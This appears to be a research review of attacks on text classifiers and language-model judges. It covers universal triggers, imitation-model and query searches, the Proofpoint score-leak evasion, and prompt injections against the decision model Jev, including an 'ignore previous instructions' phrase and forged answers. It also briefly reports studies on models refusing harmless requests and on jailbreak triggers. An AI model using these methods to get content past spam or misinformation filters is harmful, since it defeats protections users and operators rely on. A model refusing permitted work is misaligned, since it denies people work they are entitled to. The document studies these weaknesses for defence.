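One way to find a trigger is to build an imitation model. The attacker sends texts to the target, records the answers, trains a copy on them, and runs the gradient search on the copy. Dalvi and colleagues used a simple version of this in 2004. In each round of their repeated game, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes filter on the real, more complicated filter's classifications, and the copy performed about as well as the original. Researchers have since imitated commercial translation systems. For the attack to work, the copy has to share the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

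Another method is to find a trigger on a similar model and hope that it transfers, which needs no queries to the target. Wallace and colleagues had some success with this in question answering, as described earlier. It often helped to search on two models at once that differed only in their random starting points. This raised the success of a trigger for "who" questions on one unseen model from 15.4% to 33.5%, though triggers for "why" questions didn't improve. All of these models were trained on the same dataset, whereas someone attacking Gmail is unlikely to have a model trained on the same data as its filter. Lowd and Meek used a cruder form of the same idea when they compiled lists of good words from news articles and a public spam archive, in place of the filter's private training data.

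The remaining method works when a system returns probabilities. If it gives the attacker's preferred label a probability p, the attacker can calculate the loss as −log p and compare candidate triggers without gradients. Arockiaraj and colleagues tried a simple version, drawing words at random and keeping those with the lowest loss. This cut accuracy on positive reviews to 11%, close to the 9% from the gradient search. But the search again allowed opinionated words, which are common enough to find at random. The researchers could also query their own model without limit. On somebody else's service, testing 1,000 candidates on 50 messages each would take 50,000 queries. Researchers have used a query search on Jev, the commercial decision model.

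### Why a trigger works on text the attacker never saw

It is not very surprising that a trigger carries over from the attacker's sample to new texts of the same kind. A short trigger has too little room to memorise the sample. Suppose an attacker picks the best of all 8 trillion three-token triggers using 2,000 randomly chosen texts. A standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality applied to every possible trigger at once, gives

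gap ≤ √( (ln(8 × 10¹²) + ln 20) / (2 × 2,000) ) ≈ 0.09

With 95% confidence, the trigger's success rate on new texts is at most about 9 percentage points below its rate on the sample. This bound assumes that the new texts come from the same source as the sample. It does not apply if the attacker moves from film reviews to email, or if the operator retrains the model.

The bound also doesn't explain why a trigger that works on the sample should exist at all. For images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest change that would flip each picture's label and compared the directions of these changes. In a linear classifier with two labels, all the directions lie along a single line. In a deep network they varied far less than chance would predict, and most lay close to a space with relatively few dimensions. A random change of a fixed size flipped only 10% of labels, but a random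 change of the same size within the space spanned by the 100 main directions flipped 38%, on pictures not used to find that space. The optimised universal pattern flipped 85%. In this respect a deep network is a bit like a linear filter, but with a limited set of shared weak directions instead of one.

For text, the best-supported explanation for why the weak directions are shared is that models learn shortcuts. These are patterns that predict the right label in the training data but aren't what makes the label right.

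The clearest case is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for training models to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To create it, researchers showed paid workers a sentence and asked them to write one new sentence of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the new sentences alone. Without the originals, it should have had to guess, which would give about 34% accuracy, but it got 67% right.

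The workers' wording contained clues to the label. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity, and "cat", apparently because so many of the original sentences described dogs. The instructions may also have contributed. Their example described two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of entailment.

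Gururangan and colleagues ranked these clues by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

The score is zero if a word appears in a class as often as chance would predict, and high if it appears much more often. "Nobody" had the highest score for contradiction, though it appeared in only about 0.1% of the contradicting sentences.

Wallace and colleagues found the same word, "nobody", by gradient search. Putting it in front of the second sentence in entailment pairs cut the accuracy of one model used in the search from 89.46% to 0.15%, and that of another from 89.49% to 0.03%. The accuracy of a third model, which they had left out of the search, fell from 90.88% to 0.50%. Most of the other trigger words also ranked near the top for PMI.

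They then worked in reverse, taking high-ranking words straight from the statistics without searching any model. "No", "tv" and "naked" cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%. This is strong evidence for the shortcut explanation. It also means that someone with the training data can sometimes find a working trigger without using the model, as Lowd and Meek did with their news articles.

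Negation words are questionable triggers, though, because they can change a sentence's meaning. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a fact-checking model, in which 8 of the 18 top triggers were negation words. These were very effective, but they also reversed the meaning of the claims, so the model's new answer wasn't necessarily wrong. Effective triggers were harder to find when they had to preserve the meaning. In the SNLI experiments, "tv" is a more convincing trigger than "nobody" because adding "tv" doesn't contradict anything.

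A universal trigger can't exploit every shortcut a model learns. Wallace and colleagues largely failed to push SNLI models towards entailment, and even their best trigger words left accuracy on contradiction pairs at about 61% or higher. They suspect that the models treat words shared by the two sentences as a sign of entailment. A fixed word can't increase the overlap in every pair, because the words differ from pair to pair.

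Word statistics also explain less of why triggers work in question answering. Triggers built from words that often surround the answers did only slightly better than the attacker's chosen answer inserted on its own. The models seemed to rely on a more general pattern, selecting text that fits the type of question. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why".

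A rival account comes from research on images. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes evidence that a universal pattern acts as a feature itself, one so strong that the network treats the picture underneath as noise. This fits the trigger "nobody" fairly well, since the model's answer hardly depended on the sentences that followed. The two accounts may be compatible, because this one describes what happens when the model processes the trigger, while the earlier one explains how the model came to give a single word so much influence.

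### Whether better models lose the shortcuts

Cleaner training data should help remove these shortcuts, but the data is hard to clean. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, where it would become a new clue. They suggested balancing the clues across labels instead. The problem also extends beyond SNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work showing that models given only the second sentence beat the obvious baseline on six of ten such datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in sentence pairs written by language models instead of the hurried workers.

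Larger models still pick up accidental patterns, although their far more varied training text might dilute any one shortcut. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, all since superseded. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", the smallest of the Claude models answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The form of the question had apparently set off a habit of correcting the user. Using an open model whose training data they could inspect, Murray and colleagues traced many such failures to particular patterns in the data.

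The models differed widely, and their ranking depended on the type of failure. Murray and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would make each model refuse a harmless request. Of the prompts the search settled on, 100% worked on GPT-5.1 and 1% on Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus wrote unnecessary code in response to 32% of the prompts designed to provoke that, while GPT-5.1 never did. These figures come from a search for failures, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users see them. The failures also depended on combinations of features in a prompt. Murray and colleagues didn't look for a fixed string that works on almost any input, and a model could keep many shortcuts without any being strong enough to make such a string work.

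Other recent work also leaves the question open. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) concludes that language models rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject matter. It calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies could check the training data, and it didn't test reasoning models. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) says that confident errors caused by accidental associations persist as models grow.

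Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues left a theoretical account of their shared directions to future research, and Lowd and Meek's guarantees cover only linear filters. None of this work provides a way to calculate from a neural model's size or accuracy whether it has a universal trigger, or how long that trigger would have to be. Lowd and Meek's more accurate filter had larger weights for an attacker to exploit, so accuracy on ordinary mail is a poor guide to how well a filter resists attack.

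## Laboratory attacks on spam and fake-news classifiers

Researchers train their own classifiers and attack them to find out whether neural filters have universal triggers. The results are easy to misread because most experiments on spam and fake news tested input-specific attacks, and much of the work on universal triggers used film reviews.

### Universal triggers on film reviews

Film reviews are a convenient stand-in for spam because each has one of two labels and thousands of labelled examples are public. Wallace and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from reviews, and had white-box access to their classifiers. Adding three words to positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a counterpart for negative reviews cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Against a more accurate classifier, a single made-up word of four characters reduced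 accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5% on positive reviews and from 90.1% to 52.2% on negative ones.

Newer classifiers start from a language model already trained on a large amount of text. That training didn't protect DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's language model BERT. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), a five-token trigger cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and a ten-token trigger to 0.4%.

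In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured how much gibberish triggers stand out. The words in one of the 2019 triggers had an average frequency of 14 in the review data, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. They therefore searched for triggers that read like English, using a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase rather than choosing words one by one. They used gradients to adjust the numbers so that the classifier made more mistakes, and limited how far the numbers could move to keep the phrases fluent. They repeated this from 256 random starting points and chose the phrase that best balanced damage and fluency.

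They also ran the older method against the same classifier, an LSTM (a neural network that processes a text word by word), and its gibberish triggers lowered accuracy more than the natural ones did. With eight-word triggers, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 89.0% to 27.0% for the natural phrase and to 15.5% for gibberish. On negative reviews, it fell from 82.6% to 8.6% and 2.9% respectively.

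Paid raters who compared the two kinds of trigger found the new kind more natural 78% of the time and the old, gibberish kind more natural 11% of the time. When they saw one text at a time, they judged 44% of the texts with a new trigger to be natural, compared with 23% of those with an old trigger and 83% of those with no trigger. People who read an attacked message will therefore often notice something odd, but filters block or deliver most mail before anyone reads it.

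Song and colleagues kept opinion words out of their triggers. A phrase about energy efficiency still cut accuracy on negative reviews to 20.0%, which is good evidence that a fluent but irrelevant phrase can work. Some of their other triggers are less convincing. For example, the eight-word phrase for positive reviews is about an accident, and gloomy words may count against a film even if they express no opinion of it.

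Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed triggers that express opinions. Their fluent phrases cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. In the same paper, putting "bad bad bad" in front of every review, without any search, cut accuracy to 38%, so about 60% of the drop required no knowledge of the model. The reviews that the model still classified correctly with one fluent trigger included several that mention a fault and then praise the film, perhaps because the model had learned to give the second half more weight. The figures come from the development set. Wallace and colleagues had used that set to search for triggers and a separate test set to measure their effect.

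### Triggers in claims and comments

A fact-checking model's task is closer to misinformation filtering. Given a claim and a passage of evidence, it classifies whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or isn't enough to tell. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, attacked such a model with white-box access. They had fine-tuned it from RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on FEVER, a public set of claims and evidence.

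The attack used a universal trigger, a single word placed in front of every claim. On supported claims, the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls as errors increase, dropped from 0.938 to an average of 0.060 across the ten most effective words. But many of the most effective words were negations, which can reverse a claim's meaning and so make the model's new answer correct.

Atanasova and colleagues then changed the search to also favour words that kept the claim's meaning, using a second model that rates how similar two sentences are. Only 1 of the 18 top words was a negation, compared with 8 before, and the average F1 score on supported claims was 0.702. The drop in F1 shrank from 0.88 to 0.24. Results varied widely from word to word, so some words that keep the meaning may do much more damage than the average.

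They also had the language model GPT-2 write new claims around the trigger words. The fact-checking model's F1 score was 0.635 on the claims with meaning-preserving words, compared with 0.866 on ordinary claims. These claims mostly read well, but GPT-2 wrote each one for a particular passage of evidence, so this version of the attack is input-specific.

Some fake-news detectors use readers' comments as well as the article, so an attacker who doesn't control the article can still try to influence the result by commenting on it. Le, Wang and Lee (2020) attacked five of these detectors in *MALCOM*. They trained a text generator to write comments that look ordinary, stay on topic and push the detector towards classifying the article as real. The attack is input-specific because each article gets its own comment, but it takes less computation than most because the attacker trains the generator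 once and then only has to run it.

Le and colleagues tested this on about 4,800 articles from the fact-checking site GossipCop and about 5,500 rumours and other stories from PHEME, a collection covering nine breaking news events. With white-box access to one detector, they reported success rates of 98.1% and 96.6%. Against five detectors whose internals the attack had not used, the average success rate was about 90%.

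These rates overstate the effect of the attacks. The rate was already about 54% for the five detectors in a baseline that appears to involve no attack, presumably because they label many articles as real anyway. The articles in this test also had no other comments. With up to 20 genuine comments, the white-box attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time, but the attacker had to post about four comments for every ten genuine ones.

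### Rewriting one text at a time

The broadest set of experiments on misinformation classifiers uses BODEGA, a benchmark introduced in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023). The researchers ran eight published attacks, all input-specific, against four classifiers on each of four tasks: recognising highly partisan news articles, propaganda, false claims and rumours on Twitter. The attacker could see the classifier's confidence and send unlimited queries.

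Most of the attacks replace words until the classifier changes its decision. One sentence in the propaganda set began "Despite the hysteria of the left", and a classifier was 95% confident that it was propaganda. The attack tried 26 versions before it found that changing "Despite" to "Given" was enough to switch the label to "no propaganda", with 55% confidence.

BERT-ATTACK, the most successful attack on most tasks, changed 90% of decisions on news articles, 83% on claims, 72% on propaganda and 62% on rumours, averaged over the four classifiers. These rates count changes in both directions, so they include reliable articles that the classifier began to flag. The attack needed about 910 queries for each news article and 76 for each propaganda sentence.

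Larger classifiers were generally more accurate but not reliably harder to attack. Przybyła and colleagues scored attacks by combining their success with how closely the altered text resembled the original. On claims, the best attack scored 27% higher against Google's Gemma (7 billion parameters) than against BERT (340 million). On partisan news, Gemma was much harder to attack than BERT.

It is also unclear how often such rewrites keep their meaning. Przybyła and colleagues judged that 82.5% did in a favourable sample, the 80 highest-scoring examples from BERT-ATTACK against the weakest classifier. In 2024 the benchmark became the basis of a competition, Task 6 of the CheckThat! Lab. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues gave teams the classifiers and sample data and asked for small changes that would fool the classifiers (*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, 2024). The changes also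 had to preserve the meaning, as one team explains in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024).

Human annotators then checked a sample of the altered texts. According to the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, 318 kept their meaning, 246 changed it and 116 made no sense. So fewer than half were valid attacks, although the annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

A limit on queries weakens these attacks further. Social media sites don't disclose how many posts they accept from one user, but estimates range from 10 to 100 a day. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) therefore allowed only 50 queries per text. BERT-ATTACK, which had changed 90% of decisions on partisan news with unlimited queries, now changed none against a BERT classifier. It starts by removing words one at a time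 to find which ones affect the classifier's decision. The average article had 709 words, so the attack ran out of queries before it could replace any.

The TREPAT attack uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text, which reduces the number of attempts needed. Its simpler version changed 30% of BERT's decisions on news articles, 17% on rumours, 56% on propaganda and 64% on claims. The full version makes smaller changes to the text and succeeded less often, changing 18.5% of decisions on news articles. These tests favoured the attacker because they revealed the classifier's numeric confidence, which real sites normally hide.

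A universal trigger would have its greatest advantage under a limit like this, because the attacker needs queries only to find it. Przybyła and colleagues also mention an approach in between, XARELLO, that learns which changes tend to work from many attacks on the same classifier and then needs far fewer queries for each new text. They note that this learning may not be possible if the operator updates the classifier often.

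### Spam classifiers

Two recent studies attacked spam classifiers, but neither searched for a universal trigger. The first, *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), used two large language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, as filters by asking them whether a message was spam. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

The main attack was input-specific and used only the filter's answers, not its probabilities. A language model explained why the message looked like spam, turned the explanation into instructions for disguising the message, rewrote it, and checked that the new version was similar enough to the original. If the filter still answered "spam", the cycle started again, up to eight times. On a public collection of SMS messages, 51.5% of the spam that GPT-4o had originally caught got past it after rewriting, as did 63.5% of the spam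 that Llama had caught. On a second set of spam, the rates were 47.4% and 61.3%.

Some of the rewritten messages would have been useless to a spammer. Sultana and colleagues found that the attack often replaced suspicious links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. They say a spammer could put the real details back by hand, but those details might cause the filter to flag the message again. The success rates include messages without the real details.

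Adding words to a spam message does not change its correct label, because an advertisement surrounded by friendly words is still an advertisement. A universal trigger would therefore be easier to evaluate on spam than on film reviews or claims, where added words can change the correct label.

The attack on GPT-4o cost about 7 cents per message. Spammers may be able to afford this because they can send the same rewritten message to many people. The cost depends on the number of different messages rather than the number of recipients, which makes a universal trigger less of an advantage. It would matter more if a filter recognised mass copies and forced spammers to keep changing the wording.

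Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) tested a much simpler attack in *Evasion Attacks*. They trained DistilBERT on the SMS Spam Collection, a public set of 5,574 messages, and it classified 98.75% of the test messages correctly. They took a few spam messages, replaced some letters with similar-looking characters, inserted extra spaces and added a short, polite phrase at the end. None of the altered messages they show was reclassified as "not spam".

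Hummel and colleagues chose the polite phrase without using the model, so their test can't show whether a search would have found a universal trigger. It does suggest that a spammer can't rely on just any harmless phrase.

### One fixed text against a text for each input

Two of these studies tested both kinds of attack on the same classifiers. Le and colleagues compared their generated comments with a universal trigger, which they found using Wallace and colleagues' method and added to the start of a comment copied from another article. Sultana and colleagues compared their rewrites with a prompt injection. The first four rows of the table come from Le and colleagues, and the rest from Sultana and colleagues. LIAR is a public set of short political statements for testing fake-news detection.

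| Classifier and data | Attacker's access | Success with one fixed text | Success with a text for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comment-based detector, GossipCop | White-box | 92.9% | 98.1% |
| One comment-based detector, PHEME | White-box | 95.1% | 96.6% |
| Five other detectors, GossipCop (average) | Black-box | 77.0% | 92.1% |
| Five other detectors, PHEME (average) | Black-box | 77.2% | 86.5% |
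| GPT-4o, SMS spam | Black-box | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o, second spam set | Black-box | 0.7% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o, LIAR | Black-box | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, SMS spam | Black-box | 38.1% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, second spam set | Black-box | 67.3% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3-70B, LIAR | Black-box | 100% | 100% |

With white-box access, the universal trigger did nearly as well as the tailored comments, but on the other detectors it did much worse than they did. Even the 77% success rate overstates the trigger's effect. When Le and colleagues copied a genuine comment from a related article that had the label they wanted, without adding a trigger, the attack still succeeded about 74% of the time, so the trigger contributed only 3 or 4 percentage points. However, they had restricted the trigger to words typical of the article's topic, and an unrestricted one might have done better.

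For the language models, results depended more on the model than on the attack. GPT-4o almost completely ignored the fixed instruction, which Sultana and colleagues attribute to its training to prioritise the operator's instructions over text from users. Llama was much easier to mislead this way, and on the second spam set the fixed instruction even worked better than the tailored rewrites. But the attacker has to know what question the operator is asking to inject a suitable answer.

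### What the datasets leave out

The five fake-news detectors that Le and colleagues attacked were right only 61% to 78% of the time before the attack. About 60% of the GossipCop articles and 64% of the PHEME stories were real, so a program that labelled everything "real" would have done about as well as the worst detectors. A platform probably wouldn't let such inaccurate detectors remove posts, and fooling them is weak evidence that better ones could be fooled.

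The labels can also be much cruder than "true" and "false". In BODEGA's news task, journalists rated the bias of whole outlets, and every article from a highly partisan outlet counts as not credible. A classifier trained on these labels recognises styles of writing and can't check facts. If changing a few words reverses its decision, the attacker has disguised the article's style but hasn't necessarily made a false story pass as true.

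Results from film reviews may not apply to news articles. Przybyła and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a fake-news classifier withstood attacks much better than classifiers for topics or sentiment. The length of news articles could make some attacks easier and others harder. A word-swapping attack has more places to make changes in a long article, but a three-word trigger makes up a much smaller part of an article than of a one-sentence review.

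Song and colleagues made triggers on one-sentence reviews and tried them on a classifier for IMDB reviews, which are usually several paragraphs long. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on positive reviews and 18 on negative ones. Their best eight-word triggers had cut accuracy on the one-sentence reviews by 62 and 74 points. The difference may not be due to length alone, because the IMDB classifier was also trained on different reviews.

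Hardly any of these experiments used signals other than text. CSI, one of the detectors that Le and colleagues attacked, normally also analyses the network of users who discuss an article, but they had to leave that part out because the datasets lack the data it needs. An attacker would probably use a group of new accounts to comment on the same story, which the network analysis might have detected. Similarly, the SMS Spam Collection contains messages but no sending history or complaints from recipients.

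Researchers have reasons to accept these limits. Przybyła and colleagues argue that trying to get misinformation past a live platform would be illegal in most countries and would spread misinformation if it succeeded.

### Whether triggers transfer between models

Early studies found that triggers made for one model could also work against others. Wallace and colleagues reported this transfer on all the datasets they considered, though it was only partial for question answering. Song and colleagues tested an LSTM and a BERT classifier trained on the same reviews. Triggers made for the LSTM reduced BERT's accuracy by 14 percentage points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Triggers made for BERT reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 41 and 25 points, respectively.

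By contrast, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that triggers did not transfer consistently among 13 open chat models. The triggers were meant to make a model answer requests that it would normally refuse. Depending on the method of safety training, some models were extremely hard to attack even with triggers optimised directly on them. On the more vulnerable models, most triggers also worked for new kinds of requests.

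The difference may come from how much the models have in common. Wallace et al. and Song et al. mostly tested classifiers trained on the same labelled examples, so they could have learned the same shortcuts. Chat models vary more in their training data and methods. But shared data doesn't guarantee transfer. Le et al. trained all their detectors on the same data, and their universal trigger still lost most of its advantage over a copied comment when used against other detectors.

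Tailored rewrites may transfer better than triggers. Of the SMS messages that got past GPT-4o, 86% also got past another classifier not used in the attack, as did 99% of those from the second spam set. The other classifier already missed about 10% of ordinary spam, but that explains only a small part of these rates. A more likely reason is that the rewriting removed links and other signs of spam that any classifier would use. A nonsense trigger leaves those signs in place, so it can transfer only if both models have the same weakness.

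## Attacks by researchers on commercial mail filters and decision models

A successful attack on a commercial product is better evidence of a real risk than an attack on the researchers' own classifier, because the vendor chose the training data and decided what an attacker can see. In 2019 researchers attacked a mail filter sold by Proofpoint, and in October 2026 another group published an attack on Jev, a decision model that developers can rent. Only the second group measured how often one fixed text worked on inputs the group had not used to find that text.

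### Leaked scores at Proofpoint

Researchers at the company Silent Break Security carried out the attack on Proofpoint Email Protection. They published their code under the name Proof Pudding and presented the work at DerbyCon, a hacker conference. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* classes the attack as an exercise. OpenCVE (2020) lists the flaw as CVE-2019-20634, its number in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

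Proofpoint's filter wrote spam scores into email headers. Researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the classifier on them, and examined the copy to learn which words earned good scores. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that they then used what they learned to get emails past the live system.

Headers containing the filter's scores normally reach only the recipient, but an outsider could sometimes get them by emailing an address that didn't exist. The company's own mail server might then return a bounce message that included the scores. Proofpoint named this as one of the conditions for the attack.

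Proofpoint replied that most customers used a second engine, which scores mail separately for each recipient, and that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. MLX, the engine that the researchers had copied, did not block viruses or malware. Proofpoint advised customers to stop the bounces by rejecting mail for nonexistent addresses before it reached their own servers.

Separate scoring for each recipient is probably the best of these points, and it rests on the same idea as Graham's argument against lists of innocent words. The five-minute updates are less reassuring, because a new rule against a current spam campaign may not change how the classifier treats ordinary words. Proofpoint didn't say how often it retrained the classifier itself. It acknowledged that the flaw affected every version of the product, and it offered changes to settings as remedies.

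Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, or "low", and Intruder's *CVE-2019-20634* lists the same figure. The rating is for an attack that is difficult to carry out, reveals a little confidential information and damages nothing. That seems fair for the leak of scores, but it doesn't include harm from emails an attacker could write afterwards.

This case only partly amounts to a universal attack. AVID describes a filter that gives each word a numeric score and judges the email on the total, which would make a list of good words reusable, like Lowd and Meek's lists. But neither AVID nor Proofpoint gives a success rate or reports whether the same words worked for different companies or for how long. The case is good evidence that outsiders could learn reusable facts about a commercial filter, but weak evidence that any single text would have got most spam through.

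### What Jev does

The company TypeSafe launched Jev in September 2026. TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, described Jev as a new kind of model for decisions inside software (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). It answers in at most half a second and costs about 4 cents per million input tokens. Almeida suggested using it to classify, route and score material, and to check other models' output.

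A request to Jev puts the developer's question and the content to judge in separate fields. The design guarantees only that each answer has the permitted form, although Almeida wrote that Jev can't hallucinate. If the options are "yes" and "no", an attacker only needs to make Jev pick the wrong one.

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested version 1.13 of Jev through its public interface. Their attacker could add text to the end of the content but couldn't change the question, and saw only the probabilities Jev returned. Someone who emails an application built on Jev is in roughly the same position, but usually wouldn't see the probabilities.

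### Ordinary prompt injections failed

Liu and colleagues first tried instructions known to work on other language models. They gave Jev emails and asked whether each one mentioned a machine learning course. Some injections simply asked for the wrong answer, in English or Chinese, or told Jev to ignore its previous instructions. Others hid the request in HTML comments, repeated it 30 times, or forged the end of the email and added a fake answer from Jev.

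The researchers compared each injected email with the clean email and with a harmless variation of similar form. They counted an injection as successful only if Jev judged the clean email and the harmless variation correctly but the injected email incorrectly. No injection succeeded in 10,240 paired tests. These tests covered only about a thousand different injected emails, because they included four versions of the question and two or three repeats of each request, but zero successes is still a strong result. Five of the injections also failed on all 264 documents from nine other datasets.

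The separate fields for the developer's question and the email may be part of the reason. When Liu and colleagues put a request for the wrong answer in the developer's question, the probability of the right answer fell by 8.4 percentage points. The same request in the email changed it by less than 0.3 points.

The researchers' first injections were all fixed in advance, and against them Jev appeared about as resistant as GPT-4o did in Sultana and colleagues' spam tests. But an attacker who can see probabilities can use them to adjust the text.

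### One searched suffix per dataset

Liu and colleagues then searched for a suffix, a short text added at the end of the content. They made small random changes to candidate texts, queried Jev with each one, and kept those that most increased the probability of the wrong answer. The search did not require gradients or a second language model.

The researchers began with input-specific attacks, allowing up to 2,000 queries per document. Across nine datasets, these attacks changed Jev's correct "yes" to "no" for 58 of 180 documents (32%).

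To find a universal suffix, the researchers scored each candidate by its average effect on ten training documents, much as Wallace and colleagues had averaged over a batch of texts. They then added the best suffix to documents not used in the search. In total, the nine suffixes flipped the decision on 114 of these 264 documents, or 43%.

| Documents | Question put to Jev | Average length in tokens | Flipped by a search for each document | Unseen documents flipped by one suffix |
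|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | Does it ask about a person or people? | 15 | 13 of 20 | 17 of 30 |
| News texts | Is it about sports? | 50 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 30 |
| Encyclopedia entries | Is it about a company? | 66 | 1 of 20 | 19 of 30 |
| Posts from Yahoo! Answers | Is it about sports? | 86 | 9 of 20 | 10 of 30 |
| Patent abstracts | Is it about chemistry or metallurgy? | 109 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
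| Research abstracts | Is it about computer science? | 261 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 30 |
| Newsgroup posts | Is it mainly about space or astronomy? | 283 | 11 of 20 | 10 of 24 |
| Human rights judgments | Does it concern torture or degrading treatment? | 2,163 | 3 of 20 | 17 of 30 |
| Full research papers | Is it about computer science? | 2,831 | 1 of 20 | 15 of 30 |

The universal suffix did better than the tailored ones on four of the nine datasets, which is unusual because tailored attacks mostly won in the laboratory comparisons. But the comparison was uneven, since a universal search could use about 50,000 queries (5,000 candidates on ten documents each), while a tailored search could use only 2,000 on its single document. The tailored searches were also still finding new flips when their queries ran out.

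The results varied a lot between datasets. For news texts and research abstracts, the search never found a suffix that moved the average training document across the decision threshold, and the best candidates changed the decision on only 10% of unseen documents. With one suffix per dataset, it's hard to tell whether Jev is more robust on those tasks or the search happened to miss a better suffix.

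Long documents did not reliably dilute a short trigger, at least for this model. The suffix for full research papers made up about 0.5% of the text and still flipped the model's decision on half of them.

Liu and colleagues also ran a universal search on the emails. The resulting suffix flipped the answer for 14 of 30 unseen emails (47%). A spammer would also want to turn a "yes" into a "no", but the question here was still whether an email mentioned a machine learning course, so the 47% is not a spam evasion rate.

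### The controls and the forbidden words

For every unseen document, "yes" was the correct answer and Jev had given it a probability of at least 0.8, so flipping a document meant changing a confident answer. Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers asked about each document ten times and counted it as flipped only if most of the answers were wrong.

The researchers ran the same 264 documents without a suffix and with a neutral note in its place, and none flipped in either case. The handwritten text from which the searches had started also flipped none of these documents, though it flipped 2 of 30 emails. Nearly all of the effect therefore comes from the search rather than from adding extra words. When the researchers repeated the main test with fresh queries, the suffixes flipped 122 documents instead of 114.

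The right answer also had to stay the same, so for each question Liu and colleagues listed words that a suffix could not contain. A suffix for the email task couldn't include "machine", "learn" or "course", and one for sports news couldn't include "team" or "league". They also limited suffixes to 32 tokens.

This works very well for the email question, because an email that mentions a course still mentions it after an unrelated sentence is added. It is also convincing for a 2,000-token court judgment. It is weaker for the short questions, which averaged 15 tokens and received a 12-token suffix, so the attacker wrote almost half of the resulting text. Leaving that dataset out lowers the overall rate only slightly, to 97 of 234, or 41%. The researchers left film reviews out of their totals because no list of forbidden words could ensure that the right answer stayed the same.

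The 43% also depends on the application's decision threshold. Liu and colleagues counted a flip when the probability of "no" rose above 0.5. Their suffixes raised the average probability from below 0.1 to between 0.36 and 0.55, depending on the dataset, so many documents ended up close to that threshold. If a filter blocked a message only when "yes" reached 0.9, as a cautious operator might do to protect legitimate mail, the suffixes would probably succeed more often. They would succeed less often if the filter sent every uncertain case to a person, who would then have more to read.

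### A pattern that Jev doesn't treat as an order

None of the suffixes contained an explicit instruction to give a particular answer, and several looked like scrambled fragments. Liu and colleagues tested whether Jev was still treating them as instructions. When they shuffled the words of each suffix, it no longer changed any of Jev's answers. When they deleted or reversed one important word, the suffix changed Jev's answer on at most 4% of documents. A hidden instruction should still work after some rewording, so these results suggest that Jev had learned to react to particular words in a particular order.

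The researchers also added a warning to the developer's question, telling Jev to treat the content as untrusted and not to follow instructions in it. On four datasets the number of flipped documents fell from 42 to 7, but on the other five it rose from 80 to 148 out of 150. They attribute the rise to words in the warning that happened to strengthen the pattern. This looks a lot like the shortcuts in older classifiers, such as the one behind the trigger "nobody".

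The suffixes' success also depended on how the question was asked. Most of the tests asked Jev whether a statement was true. When the researchers asked it to choose between named options on the same five datasets, the suffixes flipped its decision on none of the 150 documents. But suffixes from a new search aimed at the named options flipped its decision on 22 of 60 documents in the two datasets where they compared the results.

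### One suffix across several tasks

Unlike a conventional spam classifier, Jev can do many jobs, so Liu and colleagues also tried each of the nine suffixes on the other eight datasets, without further search. This gave 72 pairs of suffix and dataset, with 20 documents in each.

The suffix found on full research papers flipped 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets: news texts, encyclopedia entries, patent abstracts, research abstracts and newsgroup posts. But it flipped only 50% of new papers from its own dataset and 45% of the court judgments.

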